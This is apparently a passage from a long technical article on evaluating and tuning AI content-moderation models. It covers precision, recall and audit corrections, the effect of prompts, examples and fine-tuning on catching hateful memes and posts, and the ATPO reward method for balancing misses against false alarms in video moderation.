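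Fewer mistakes don't necessarily mean higher precision. A platform that removes half as much content with the same precision also makes half as many mistakes, and Meta did act on less content in a range of policy areas. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) was the first to report precision, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram worldwide. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025. By mid-2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The estimate for December 2024 implies a precision of 80% to 90%, so removals have probably become somewhat more accurate.

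None of these updates gives a recall figure. The nearest substitute is prevalence, Meta's estimate of how often rule-breaking content appears on its platforms. After the change, the prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the second increase partly to its work on reducing mistakes. By the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of violent and graphic content had reached 0.20–0.21%, an increase Meta attributed to real-world events. By then Meta had also changed how its reviewers label the samples, so these figures can't show how much of the overall rise came from the higher thresholds.

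The effect on hate is even harder to measure. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that Meta removed significantly fewer Facebook posts for hateful content. But Meta had also rewritten its rules to allow some previously prohibited posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people. The drop will therefore include some posts that no longer broke the rules and some that still did but that Meta missed.

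### Error rates and fines in law

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires companies to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation, its "possible rate of error" and any safeguards. A company can meet this duty even if its error rates are high, and the Act doesn't specify whether missed hate or false alarms are worse. The duty has applied since 17 February 2024, and the European Commission says that companies must report at least once a year. Small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform.

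Davy argues that recall reflects users' right to a safe experience and precision reflects their freedom of expression, so publishing both measures would show how a platform balances safety and free expression. But most of the figures the Act requires are counts, such as the number of removals and appeals. Davy traces them to a 2020 questionnaire in which the Commission asked companies what they already published voluntarily. A year earlier, independent experts had asked Facebook to publish precision and recall. The newer reporting template includes both, but only for automated systems.

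The first reports under that template have many other problems. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the reports from the eight largest social media platforms with 630 million records in the EU's database of moderation decisions. Every platform had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and some platforms' reports conflicted with their database records. X took a median of 31 days to send its decisions to the database. These problems would make it risky to compare error rates between platforms, even if they all used the same definitions.

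Fines for leaving illegal content up can make misses more expensive. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and the EU's Digital Services Act allows up to 6%. Tonneau and colleagues point out that preventing 80% of engagement with English-language hate would cost far less than the British maximum. The cost for all eight languages (7.9% of revenue) would exceed the EU maximum, although EU law doesn't cover most of that content.

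Still, a platform will care about the fine it expects to pay, which may be much smaller than the maximum. Germany's earlier law on illegal content, the NetzDG, allowed fines of up to €50 million. Twitter removed German-language hate no more often than hate in languages without such a law, though the samples were too small to rule out a moderate difference. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that the law had little effect because the actual fines punished reporting and procedural failures. The first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was also for breaches of transparency rules.

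### Audits that undercount harm

Researchers and regulators also use models to estimate how much harmful content a platform shows. If the model has low recall, the estimate can be far too low. System A flags 42 of the 10,000 posts, so an audit that simply counted flags would report that 0.42% were hateful, when the true figure is 2%. An audit with B would report 3.2%. Both can be corrected:

true share = flagged share × precision / recall

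Multiplying the flagged share by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds the misses. The result is 2% for both A (0.42% × 0.952 / 0.20) and B (3.2% × 0.50 / 0.80).

Saffari and Pierri applied this correction to their TikTok audit, using the precision and recall they had measured in each country. It multiplied the harm rate by 1.50 in France, 1.34 in Italy and 1.21 in Sweden. Differences in recall can therefore change which country has the highest measured rate. Before correction, Italy had the highest rate at every age. After correction, it still had the highest rate for the accounts aged 13, 16 and 19, but at age 40 France had the highest, with about 49% against 38% in Italy and 33% in Sweden.

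The correction has a weakness that matters here. Precision depends on how common harmful content is, so it may not carry over from a small labelled sample to a larger one. A different formula uses the false positive rate (FPR) instead:

true share = (flagged share − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

The published precision and recall figures fit only one plausible set of counts for the three countries, so the two methods can be compared.

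| Country | Flagged in labelled sample | Flagged in full audit | Corrected with precision and recall | Corrected with recall and FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 13% | 27% | 41% | 75% |
| Italy | 36% | 36% | 48% | 47% |
| Sweden | 29% | 28% | 34% | 32% |

The methods agree for Italy and Sweden, where Gemini flagged about the same share of videos in both samples. They disagree for France, where it flagged twice as large a share in the full audit as in the other sample. A harm rate of 75% isn't credible, but 41% may also be wrong. The French recall figure is based on 18 harmful videos, of which Gemini found six, and the full audit included many more results from searches for harmful material. The safest conclusion is that France's true rate is unknown and that its apparent lead at age 40 may be an accident of the sample.

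An audit that uses a model with low recall can still overstate harm. Gemini missed 48% of harmful videos overall and wrongly flagged about 13% of harmless ones. In a feed where less than about 21% of the videos were harmful, its false alarms would outnumber its misses, so the audit would overstate the harm. Above that share, misses would outnumber false alarms and the audit would understate the harm.

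An audit that counts several kinds of harm can also get their proportions wrong. In Yang and colleagues' test set, about 210 videos were violent and 129 were extremist, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. Qwen3-VL-235B flagged about 263 videos as violent and 28 as extremist. A regulator relying on those counts would think violence was more than nine times as common as extremism, and might direct its attention accordingly.

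## Instructions, examples and fine-tuning that raise recall

An operator whose model misses too much hate can rewrite the instructions, add labelled examples to the prompt or, with the most effort, train the model further. Any of these can raise recall just by making the model flag more posts, but lowering the threshold would do that with almost no effort. The extra work is worthwhile only if it improves discrimination, so that the model catches more hateful posts at the same false positive rate. The operator can check for this improvement using sensitivity (d′) or the area under the curve, but not recall alone.

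### Prompting in the local language

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, tested models on memes in six languages, with instructions either in English or in the language of the meme. On Arabic memes, switching to Arabic instructions raised GPT-4o-mini's false positive rate from 0.22 to 0.57 and lowered its miss rate from 0.14 to 0.07.

The Arabic prompt halved the miss rate, but the published rates fit a sample of only about 28 hateful memes, so the misses fell from four to two. The F1 scores suggest that the sample also had roughly 250 harmless memes. If so, the prompt added nearly 90 false alarms to catch two more hateful memes. The model flagged much more and probably got worse at telling hateful memes from harmless ones, since its estimated d′ fell from about 1.9 to 1.3. Wang and colleagues think that local-language prompts made the model react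 to individual slang or aggressive words, even in harmless jokes.

The same model behaved differently in other languages. On Italian memes, the local-language prompt cut the false positive rate from 0.25 to 0.06, while the miss rate barely changed (0.35 to 0.38). On Spanish and Bengali memes, the local-language prompt increased misses. Without examples, local-language prompts lowered average macro F1 for GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL and left Gemini 2.5 Flash's score almost unchanged, although Wang and colleagues recommend such prompts.

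Small differences in this study may be noise. For English memes, the "English" and "native" prompts are both in English, yet GPT-4o-mini's false positive rate is 0.45 under one heading and 0.29 under the other. The 35-point increase on Arabic memes is more than twice that 16-point gap.

Translating captions into English didn't help either. One Arabic caption, a harmless complaint from a couple's quarrel, became "You made me hate girls", which triggered a false alarm. Wang and colleagues left the text inside the images untranslated, so the mismatch between image and caption may explain some of the loss.

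### More detailed policies

Majumdar and colleagues built their Bluesky benchmark from four sets of about 1,000 posts each: random posts, posts that Bluesky had already labelled, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. Two of the researchers labelled every post using Bluesky's definitions, with a kappa of 0.81, and a third settled disagreements. They first gave the models short label definitions, then added the platform's reasons, and then added detailed rules.

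The detailed rules roughly halved flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. Flagging less helped because most of the models flagged random posts too readily. The same rules could make a conservative model worse, since many are exceptions, such as for crude language aimed at a situation rather than a person. A policy that spelled out which stereotypes and demeaning jokes count as hate might raise recall instead, but the study didn't test one.

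With the full policy, the results depended heavily on which posts the models saw:

| Model | Random posts: precision / recall | Unlabelled lookalikes: precision / recall | Already moderated: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55% / 67% | 80% / 87% | 88% / 97% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% / 58% | 72% / 86% | 87% / 98% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% / 67% | 75% / 88% | 87% / 97% |
| Llama 4 | 30% / 83% | 65% / 93% | 87% / 96% |

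Llama 4 had higher precision on already moderated posts (87%) than on random ones (30%) because more of the moderated posts were unsafe, not because it judged them better. Annotators considered about 84% of the moderated posts unsafe, so flagging every one would have given a precision of about 84%. Llama 4 wrongly flagged about 70% of the safe posts in that set, compared with about 5% of the safe random posts.

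Recall was also much lower on random posts. An existing system had already caught the moderated posts, so they are probably easier to catch than unsafe posts in general. A team that measures recall only on past removals will therefore overestimate it. However, the random set is small. Its recall figures are consistent with a total of 24 unsafe posts, of which Gemini would have found 16, so the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's recall runs from about 47% to 82%.

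Bluesky's own moderation found only three of the 24 and raised no false alarms, so it was far more conservative than any of these models. Gemini 3.5 Flash found only 10% of the hateful memes in the Arabic test, so its result on Bluesky is a poor guide to its recall on other material. The Bluesky prompt allowed only one label per post, so the study couldn't measure how often models leave out a second or third label.

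Recall also depends on what the written criterion covers. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) had models judge the same texts against each criterion separately. On two of four datasets, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 had a recall of 89% to 94% when the criterion concerned offensive wording, but only 25% to 38% when it concerned the author's harmful intent. Accuracy on intent was still above 90%.

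Some of those misses may be labelling errors. Zhang and colleagues derived the labels from GPT-4.1's scores, and the majority view of five human annotators matched the intent label on 84% of a 200-text sample. Still, the gap is large, and it suggests that isolating a criterion doesn't ensure that a model applies it well.

### Examples in the prompt

Labelled examples can show a model which content the operator counts as a violation. Kmainasi and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B on their Arabic memes. For each test meme, they searched 3,500 labelled training memes for the most similar ones and put those in the prompt, each with its image, text and correct label.

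Their best method ranked the training memes twice, once by text similarity and once by image similarity, and scored each meme by adding 1/(60 + rank) from the two lists. A meme that ranked first for text and tenth for image would score 1/61 + 1/70, or about 0.031. The memes with the highest scores became the examples.

With five such examples, Qwen3-VL found 46 more hateful memes and raised 18 more false alarms. Its recall rose from 0.32 to 0.45 and its macro F1 from 0.64 to 0.71. But a single example lowered macro F1 from 0.64 to 0.57. Kmainasi and colleagues don't report recall for that test, so it is unclear which kind of error increased. The model may have copied the label of the only example it saw.

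The choice of examples mattered as well as the number. Five random examples gave a macro F1 of 0.65, almost the same as using no examples, so the gain came mostly from choosing similar memes as examples.

Examples can also make a model more conservative. When Wang and colleagues added one example per label to the Arabic prompt, GPT-4o-mini's false positive rate fell from 0.57 to 0.10, but its miss rate rose from 0.07 to 0.36. The same examples lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's miss rate from 0.54 to 0.33 and raised its false positive rate only from 0.02 to 0.04. With an English prompt, though, examples raised Gemini's miss rate from 0.50 to 0.61.

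#### Examples instead of a detailed policy

Majumdar and colleagues also replaced the detailed Bluesky policy with past decisions. The models received short label definitions, ten examples of each violation and ten safe posts. The best examples were "prototypical" posts, those closest to the average for their label.

On random posts, Gemini 3.5 Flash did almost as well with examples as with the full policy. It found 16 of the 24 unsafe posts either way, with 13 false alarms under the policy and 14 with examples. Switching from the policy to examples raised the number of unsafe posts GPT-5.6 found from 14 to 21, but its false alarms also rose, from about 31 to 57, so its F1 hardly changed (0.41 to 0.42).

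The set of unlabelled lookalikes is a better test of whether discrimination improved, because it has about 350 unsafe posts. On this set, GPT-5.6's estimated d′ rose only from 2.0 to 2.2, so the examples mainly made it flag more posts. Gemma 4's rose more, from about 2.2 to 2.8, but the examples weren't the only change. With examples, Gemma answered three separate questions about different groups of labels, and any "unsafe" answer flagged the post.

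When prompts used the past violations most similar to each post, the false positive rate on random posts averaged 28.7% across ten models, compared with 13.6% when they used prototypical ones. Similar examples worked best in the Arabic study, but its search was different. Kmainasi and colleagues retrieved from one pool in which most memes were harmless, so the examples retrieved for a harmless meme could also be harmless. The Bluesky prompts always contained more violations than safe posts, and the search picked the violations that looked most like the post under review, which might make almost any post look suspicious.

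Examples also cost more. Running GPT-5.6 on the whole benchmark cost $63 with the full policy and $2,001 with prototypical examples. Gemini's cost rose from $41 to $113. Gemini's provider also blocked 11.4% of requests about already moderated posts when the prompt contained examples, compared with at most 0.7% with written policies, perhaps because the examples were explicit.

#### A higher F1 with worse discrimination

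Mazzoni and Failla measured discrimination directly on text, using the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing. On captioned Bluesky posts, adding five similar past decisions raised Jev's AUC from 0.89 to 0.94, so the extra recall didn't come only from flagging more posts. On HateXplain, the same method lowered Laya's AUC from 0.60 to 0.52, so it ranked offensive posts above normal ones barely more often than chance. Its F1 still rose from 57% to 59% because it flagged so many posts.

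Examples of past decisions can also help a model choose the right label. On a test of Facebook's 41 hate-speech rules, Jev named the correct rule for 28% of violations with only the written rules and 54% with five examples as well. Its recall for violations of any kind was 98.2% without the examples and 96.5% with them, so a safe-or-unsafe score would not have shown the improvement.

### General models and specialised safety models

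On Bluesky, Majumdar and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4, a safety model that Meta built from Llama 4, had worse recall than a general model. Shieldstral, a safety model from Mistral that accepts the operator's own policy, had high recall but flagged far too many posts. The figures below are for random posts under Bluesky's policy.

| Model | Type | Share of posts flagged | Precision | Recall |
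|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | General | 7% | 30% | 83% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Safety | 7% | 16% | 50% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | General | 10% | 22% | 88% |
| Shieldstral | Safety | 34% | 7% | 96% |

Llama Guard flagged slightly more posts than Llama 4 but found fewer of the unsafe ones, so a lower threshold alone wouldn't close the gap in recall. It did even worse under the harm categories it was trained on, with 9% precision and 42% recall. It often missed targeted insults and non-explicit nudity even when the policy covered them.

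Shieldstral's result may be due more to how the researchers used it than to the model itself. They asked it ten questions about each post, one per label, and flagged the post if any score passed 0.5. If the errors were independent, a false positive rate of 4% per question would flag a third of harmless posts. Higher thresholds for some labels might prevent many of these false positives.

Size could also explain the difference, since Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and the Mistral model has 24 billion. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, but it does show that a team shouldn't choose a model only because it is called a safety model.

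### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Kmainasi and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on their 3,500 training memes with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to each weight matrix, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. At their setting, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would need about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. They trained for three passes through the data and did not fine-tune the part of the model that processes images.

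Recall rose to 0.66 and macro F1 to 0.77. The error counts and signal detection estimates below, calculated from the published recall and accuracy, show how much of the gain came from flagging more often. The last row is MARBERTv2, a much smaller Arabic model that takes only text as input.

| Model | Found | Missed | False alarms | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, instructions only | 107 | 230 | 27 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
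| Qwen3-VL-8B, five similar examples | 153 | 184 | 45 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 221 | 116 | 87 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| MARBERTv2, fine-tuned | 201 | 136 | 121 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

Both examples and fine-tuning mainly loosened Qwen's criterion. Each estimate of d′ has a standard error of about 0.1, so the gain in d′ from examples could be due to chance. Fine-tuning probably improved discrimination somewhat. The fine-tuned model found 221 hateful memes with 87 false alarms. If the usual assumptions hold, the original model would have raised about 128 false alarms to find as many.

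Recall alone can be misleading. MARBERTv2 found nearly twice as many hateful memes as Qwen did without examples or fine-tuning, because it flagged memes much more readily. Both models made 257 errors, and MARBERTv2 seems slightly worse at distinguishing hateful memes from the rest.

Fine-tuning doesn't always loosen the criterion. LLaVA probably became more conservative when Herrmann and colleagues trained it on the hateful label, although more fine-grained training labels reduced its misses. Standard fine-tuning teaches a model to copy the annotators' labels and doesn't by itself penalize a miss more than a false alarm. Reinforcement learning can add that penalty through its reward.

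Rare types of hate were still difficult to identify after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's macro F1 for naming the type of content from 0.18 to 0.33, about the same as Gemini-2.5-pro scored without fine-tuning (0.34). The training set had 706 memes that mocked a group, but only 57 that called one inferior and 10 that called for exclusion. The test set had just three exclusion memes, so identifying one more would raise recall for that type by 33 percentage points.

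The fine-tuned model would also do worse on an ordinary feed, where hateful memes are rarer. About 34% of the test memes are hateful, compared with an estimated 3.4% of the whole collection of 71,000. That estimate combines the hateful memes that annotators found with those that Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled in the rest, and it may be too low, given how much hate other Gemini models missed. At that rate, for every 10,000 memes, the fine-tuned model would find about 115 more hateful ones than the original and raise about 870 more false alarms. That is 7.6 extra false alarms for each extra hateful meme found, compared with about 0.5 on the test set. The real figure may be somewhat lower than 7.6, because the test memes were filtered for likely hate and the harmless ones among them may be unusually hard to classify.

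### A test plan for a moderation team

A team can run the following tests before it commits to a new prompt, a set of examples or a fine-tuned model.

1. Draw a random sample of the platform's posts and have people label all of them, including those that the model leaves unflagged. This gives the share of harmful posts and a realistic false positive rate.
2. Build a second set with more harmful posts to measure recall. A hundred posts per label gives a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points. Random sampling would take about 3,700 posts to find 100 unsafe ones at Bluesky's rate, and over 34,000 to find 100 hateful ones at the rate Tonneau and colleagues measured on Twitter. The team can use user reports, searches and lookalikes of past violations to find them faster, but shouldn't rely only on past removals.
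3. Mark every rule that each post breaks, then report misses, false alarms and refusals separately for each label. Split hate into open and implicit cases.
4. Run the current prompt several times to see how much the results vary by chance. Then change the wording, the language and the order of the labels, and remove any instruction to report only the most relevant categories. Keep test posts and near-copies of them out of the examples and training data.
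5. Compare the old and new versions at the same false positive rate for each label, adjusting their thresholds if the model gives scores. If the new version finds no more harmful posts at that rate, the team could have saved the effort and lowered the threshold.
6. Recalculate precision for the platform's real share of harmful posts, and count the extra false alarms for each extra catch.

For the last step, with π as the share of posts that deserve the label, R as recall and FPR as the false positive rate:

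precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Estimating a model's precision on a rare label requires a large random sample. If a model raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless posts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, with hate in 0.29% of posts and a recall of 50%, precision would be only 33%.

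## Training rewards that set the balance between errors

An operator who wants training to penalize misses more than false alarms can give harmful examples more weight in ordinary fine-tuning. Another option is reinforcement learning, in which each answer receives a numerical reward and the operator decides how much each kind of error lowers it. In Adaptive Tversky Policy Optimization (ATPO), which Yang and colleagues propose, the operator instead chooses a target ratio of misses to false alarms, and training adjusts the two penalties to approach it.

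### Three rewards for the same answer

ATPO builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which trains a model on its own answers. For each training video, the model writes eight answers with enough randomness that they differ. Each answer gets a reward, which GRPO converts into an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. GRPO limits the size of each change, and a penalty keeps the model close to the version it started from. Only reward differences within the group matter, so if all eight answers for a video get the same reward, the model learns nothing about the labels from that video.

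Yang and colleagues compare three rewards. Exact match gives 1 if the whole set of labels is right and 0 otherwise. The Jaccard reward is the answer's Jaccard index, TP / (TP + FP + FN). The Tversky reward gives each kind of error its own weight:

reward = TP / (TP + αFP + βFN)

Raising α increases the penalty for false alarms, and raising β increases the penalty for misses. With both set to 1, the formula is the same as the Jaccard index.

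Suppose a video is violent and extremist, and the model reports only the violence. This answer has one true positive, one miss and no false alarms. Its score is 0 under exact match and 1/2 under Jaccard. The Tversky reward is 1/2.5 = 0.4 if β is 1.5, and 1/1.5 = 0.67 if β is 0.5. The table shows what happens in GRPO, with advantages in brackets, if four of the eight answers report only violence, two report both labels and two report nothing.

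| Reward | Violence only | Both labels | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (+1.73) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Jaccard | 0.50 (0) | 1 (+1.41) | 0 (−1.41) |
| Tversky, α = 0.5, β = 1.5 | 0.40 (−0.14) | 1 (+1.54) | 0 (−1.26) |
| Tversky, α = 1.5, β = 0.5 | 0.67 (+0.23) | 1 (+1.15) | 0 (−1.61) |

An exact-match reward discourages a half-right answer as much as a blank one. In this case, a Jaccard reward neither encourages nor discourages the half-right answer, while a Tversky reward can do either, depending on its weights.

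The weights have less influence than the formula suggests, because an answer with no correct labels scores 0 whatever α and β are. If a video has only one correct label, missing it always costs the whole reward. β therefore matters only when a video has several labels and the model finds at least one of them. Similarly, α matters only when a false alarm accompanies a correct label. On a harmless video, any false alarm brings the reward to 0. (Correctly leaving that video unlabelled gives 0/0, which presumably counts as 1.)

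### The controller

ATPO starts with both weights at 1 and adjusts them after every training step:

1. Count the misses and false alarms in all the answers the model has just written.
2. Update a running average of each: 0.95 × old average + 0.05 × new count.
3. Divide average misses by average false alarms to get the current ratio, r.
4. Compare it with the target, r\*: error = ln(r) − ln(r\*).
5. Add 0.01 × error to a running total, u.
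6. Set β = 2 / (1 + e^(−u)) and α = 2 − β.

The running averages stop one unusual batch from changing the weights much. With the logarithm, a ratio that is double the target and one that is half the target count as equally large errors in opposite directions.

Suppose the running averages for extremism are 10 misses and 4 false alarms, the target is 0.5, and u is still 0. The next step produces 30 misses and 4 false alarms. The averages become 11 and 4, so the ratio is 2.75 and the error is ln(2.75/0.5) = 1.70. That raises u to 0.017 and β to 1.009, and lowers α to 0.991. One step has little effect, but if the ratio stayed at 2.75 for 100 steps, β would reach 1.69 and α would fall to 0.31. Missing the extremism in the earlier example would then give a reward of 0.37 instead of 0.5.

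Because u accumulates past errors, the weights keep moving in the same direction until the ratio crosses the target, and they can overshoot. Yang and colleagues tried multipliers between 0.01 and 0.2 in step 5, with a target of 1. Larger multipliers brought the ratio down quickly but made it swing around the target, while 0.01, the value they used in their main experiments, was slower and steadier.

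The paper mistakenly calls the starting point of this test "recall-dominant", which could mislead an operator. The ratio of misses to false alarms was above 1 at that point, which means that misses dominated. Elsewhere the paper correctly says that a low target favours recall.

#### One target or six

The global version of ATPO pools errors from all six labels and uses one pair of weights. The per-label version uses a separate controller for each label and combines the weighted errors into one reward for the answer. If β is 1.69 for extremism and 1 for violence, an answer that finds only the violence gets 0.37, and one that finds only the extremism gets 0.5.

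A global target can hide opposite errors on different labels. A model that missed 100 extremist videos and wrongly called 100 others violent would have a pooled ratio of 1, so a global controller with that target would not change the weights. Large zero-shot models tend to miss extremist videos and overpredict violence, which is a good reason to prefer a separate controller for each label. In Yang and colleagues' tests, however, global and separate controllers performed almost equally well with balanced targets.

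### How much the adaptive reward adds

Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with one pass through 11,036 labelled videos, then trained it for three more passes with GRPO or ATPO. They tested the resulting models on the real videos in SafeWatch-Bench-Real and on a separate set of AI-generated videos.

| Training | Jaccard, real videos | Micro F1, real videos | Jaccard, AI-generated videos |
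|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 40.7 | 42.2 | 47.2 |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 44.3 | 44.7 | 66.3 |
| Fine-tuning, three passes | 67.9 | 72.9 | 62.3 |
| GRPO, exact match | 63.4 | 67.6 | 62.2 |
| GRPO, Jaccard | 70.1 | 72.3 | 69.1 |
| ATPO, global | 75.4 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| ATPO, per label | 75.2 | 77.4 | 73.4 |

With ATPO, the Jaccard score on real videos rose from 40.7 to 75.4, but most of that gain doesn't depend on the controller. A fixed Jaccard reward reached 70.1, and three passes of ordinary fine-tuning reached 67.9. ATPO also beat the specialised model SafeWatch-8B, which scored 70.7.

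On the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as ATPO. After three passes, it reached a micro F1 of 78.1 and a macro F1 of 77.3, slightly above both versions of ATPO. Global ATPO had the higher Jaccard score, 75.5 against 74.1, but a gap that small on 820 videos could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues trained each model only once, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between runs.

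#### Videos with several labels

On the 166 test videos with at least two labels, global ATPO with the 7B model had a Jaccard score of 66.1, compared with 63.1 for the fixed reward. Macro F1 improved much more, from 52.2 to 66.4, so the gains were probably largest on labels that the fixed-reward model handled badly. ATPO flagged all but one of these videos as harmful but had more trouble naming every kind of harm in them, and its label sets matched the correct ones much less closely than on the full test set.

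#### Other datasets

ATPO's advantage also held on 500 real videos from another dataset, VHD11K, without further training. Per-label ATPO scored 68.5 on Jaccard, compared with 63.6 for the model fine-tuned for one pass. Two more passes of fine-tuning lowered that score to 57.6, and the model trained with the fixed Jaccard reward scored 59.0. Extra training on SafeWatch-Bench therefore seems to have made these last two models depend more on features of that dataset. The VHD11K result supports ATPO more strongly than its small lead over fine-tuning on Qwen3-VL-8B does, although Yang and colleagues ran the VHD11K test only with the older model.

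They also tested a SafeWatch-trained model on XD-Violence, using that dataset's category definitions. Its Jaccard score was 80.5, compared with 76.5 for the untrained model. One training pass through 395 XD-Violence examples, a tenth of the training set, raised the score to 84.6. A separate model trained on the full set reached 88.2. An operator that changes its categories may therefore need only a few hundred new labels to recover much of the benefit.

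### Targets and achieved ratios

Yang and colleagues trained five models with fixed Tversky weights and five with global ATPO targets to test whether the operator can control the balance. Each row below pairs a fixed setting with a target that should have had a similar effect. The rows are ordered from the strongest push for recall to the strongest push for precision.

| Fixed α : β | Precision / recall | Misses per false alarm | ATPO target | Precision / recall | Misses per false alarm |
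|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 5 | 81.2% / 73.2% | 1.58 | 0.2 | 66.3% / 86.6% | 0.31 |
| 1 : 2 | 79.1% / 69.9% | 1.63 | 0.5 | 76.2% / 80.7% | 0.76 |
| 1 : 1 | 71.9% / 72.6% | 0.97 | 1 | 75.7% / 78.8% | 0.84 |
| 2 : 1 | 75.0% / 71.6% | 1.20 | 2 | 75.7% / 69.1% | 1.40 |
| 5 : 1 | 73.5% / 77.5% | 0.80 | 5 | 78.6% / 67.6% | 1.75 |

With each increase in ATPO's target, the achieved ratio rose and recall fell, from 86.6% at the lowest target to 67.6% at the highest. If the targets had no effect, the five ratios would have only a 1 in 120 chance of falling in the right order, so this is fairly good evidence that the target controls the ratio, even with one run per target.

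Fixed weights did not reliably control the balance between errors. The setting that penalised misses most heavily had the highest precision, and the one that penalised false alarms most heavily had the highest recall. The GRPO example suggests one possible reason. Raising β lowers the reward for a half-right answer, which lowers the group's average, so the blank answer is penalised less (−1.26 instead of −1.61). A heavier penalty for misses can therefore do less to discourage blank answers. This can't be the full explanation, because ATPO uses the same formula and moved in the intended direction. Some of the inconsistency may just be variation between runs.

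The results from the five fixed settings also weaken the evidence that adaptive weights make the model more accurate. Yang and colleagues' main comparison uses equal fixed weights, which had the lowest micro F1 of the five, 72.3. The 1 : 5 setting reached 77.0, close to ATPO's 77.3 with a target of 1. ATPO did best with a target of 0.5, reaching 78.4, but targets of 2 and 5 gave only 72.2 and 72.7. Averaged over all five settings, the two methods differ by less than a point. The evidence that ATPO can control the balance between errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces errors overall.

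ATPO also does not reach its targets exactly. The targets spanned a 25-fold range, but the achieved ratios spanned less than sixfold. The model with a target of 2 had lower recall and slightly lower precision than the one with a target of 0.5, so an operator would have no reason to choose it.

#### Choosing a target

Yang and colleagues give the example of a children's video service that wants at least 80% recall and 60% precision on violence. The formula for the ratio gives

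0.6 × (1 − 0.8) / (0.8 × (1 − 0.6)) = 0.375

A model can reach this ratio and still fail both requirements. For instance, 30% precision and about 53% recall also give a ratio of 0.375. Yang and colleagues therefore advise training several models with different targets and checking the precision and recall of each on labelled videos like the service's own.

Trying different targets takes a lot of computing time, because the target affects the balance only during training and each new one requires another run. The reinforcement learning stage took about 20 hours on four high-end Nvidia H800 graphics processors, so trying five targets would take about 100 hours on the same machines. A later change of policy could require another round of training.

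The balance between errors also depends on the mix of videos. With all targets at 1, per-label ATPO missed 27 extremist videos and raised 25 false alarms, very close to the intended balance. If its error rates stayed the same on 10,000 videos of which 1% were extremist, it would miss about 21 and wrongly flag about 360, or 0.06 misses per false alarm. The real number of false alarms could be lower, since most videos in the test set contain some kind of harm and may be easier to mistake for extremism. An operator therefore can't assume that a target chosen on a benchmark will produce the same balance on its platform.

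### The price of high recall on extremism

In the main test of separate targets, Yang and colleagues raised the misinformation target from 1 to 5 to favour precision, and lowered the extremism target from 1 to 0.2 to favour recall. They left the other four unchanged. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Label | Correct flags / false alarms before | Correct flags / false alarms after |
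|---|---|---|
| Misinformation (target 1 → 5) | 68 / 55 | 69 / 29 |
| Extremism (target 1 → 0.2) | 102 / 25 | 122 / 262 |
| Sexual content | 177 / 32 | 146 / 20 |
| Harassment and bullying | 69 / 40 | 65 / 39 |
| Violence | 163 / 62 | 170 / 96 |
| Illegal activities | 94 / 12 | 89 / 16 |
| All labels | 673 / 226 | 661 / 462 |

Misinformation was the successful case, with false alarms nearly halved and no drop in recall. However, the achieved ratio was 1.14, far below the target of 5.

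Recall on extremism rose from 79.1% to 94.6%, but precision fell from 80.3% to 31.8%. The model found 20 more extremist videos and raised 237 more false alarms, or about 12 for each additional video found. The ratio of misses to false alarms was 0.03, far below the target of 0.2. Training had started from a model that missed most labels, so the controller may have built up a large β for extremism before recall began to rise, then had too little time to lower it.

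The change loosened the model's cut-off for extremism and also made the model worse at telling extremist videos from others. By the usual signal detection formulas, its sensitivity to extremism fell from 2.6 to 1.9. If the first model could have lowered its cut-off to reach the same recall, it would have raised about 110 false alarms, not 262. The reward may have caused some of the excess. Once α for extremism is close to 0, adding "extremism" to an otherwise correct answer barely lowers the reward, whereas a false alarm on a harmless video still loses all of it. If so, most of the 262 false alarms should be on videos that are harmful in some other way. They would then waste an extremism team's time but rarely flag a harmless video. A breakdown of the false alarms by type of video would show whether this is what happened.

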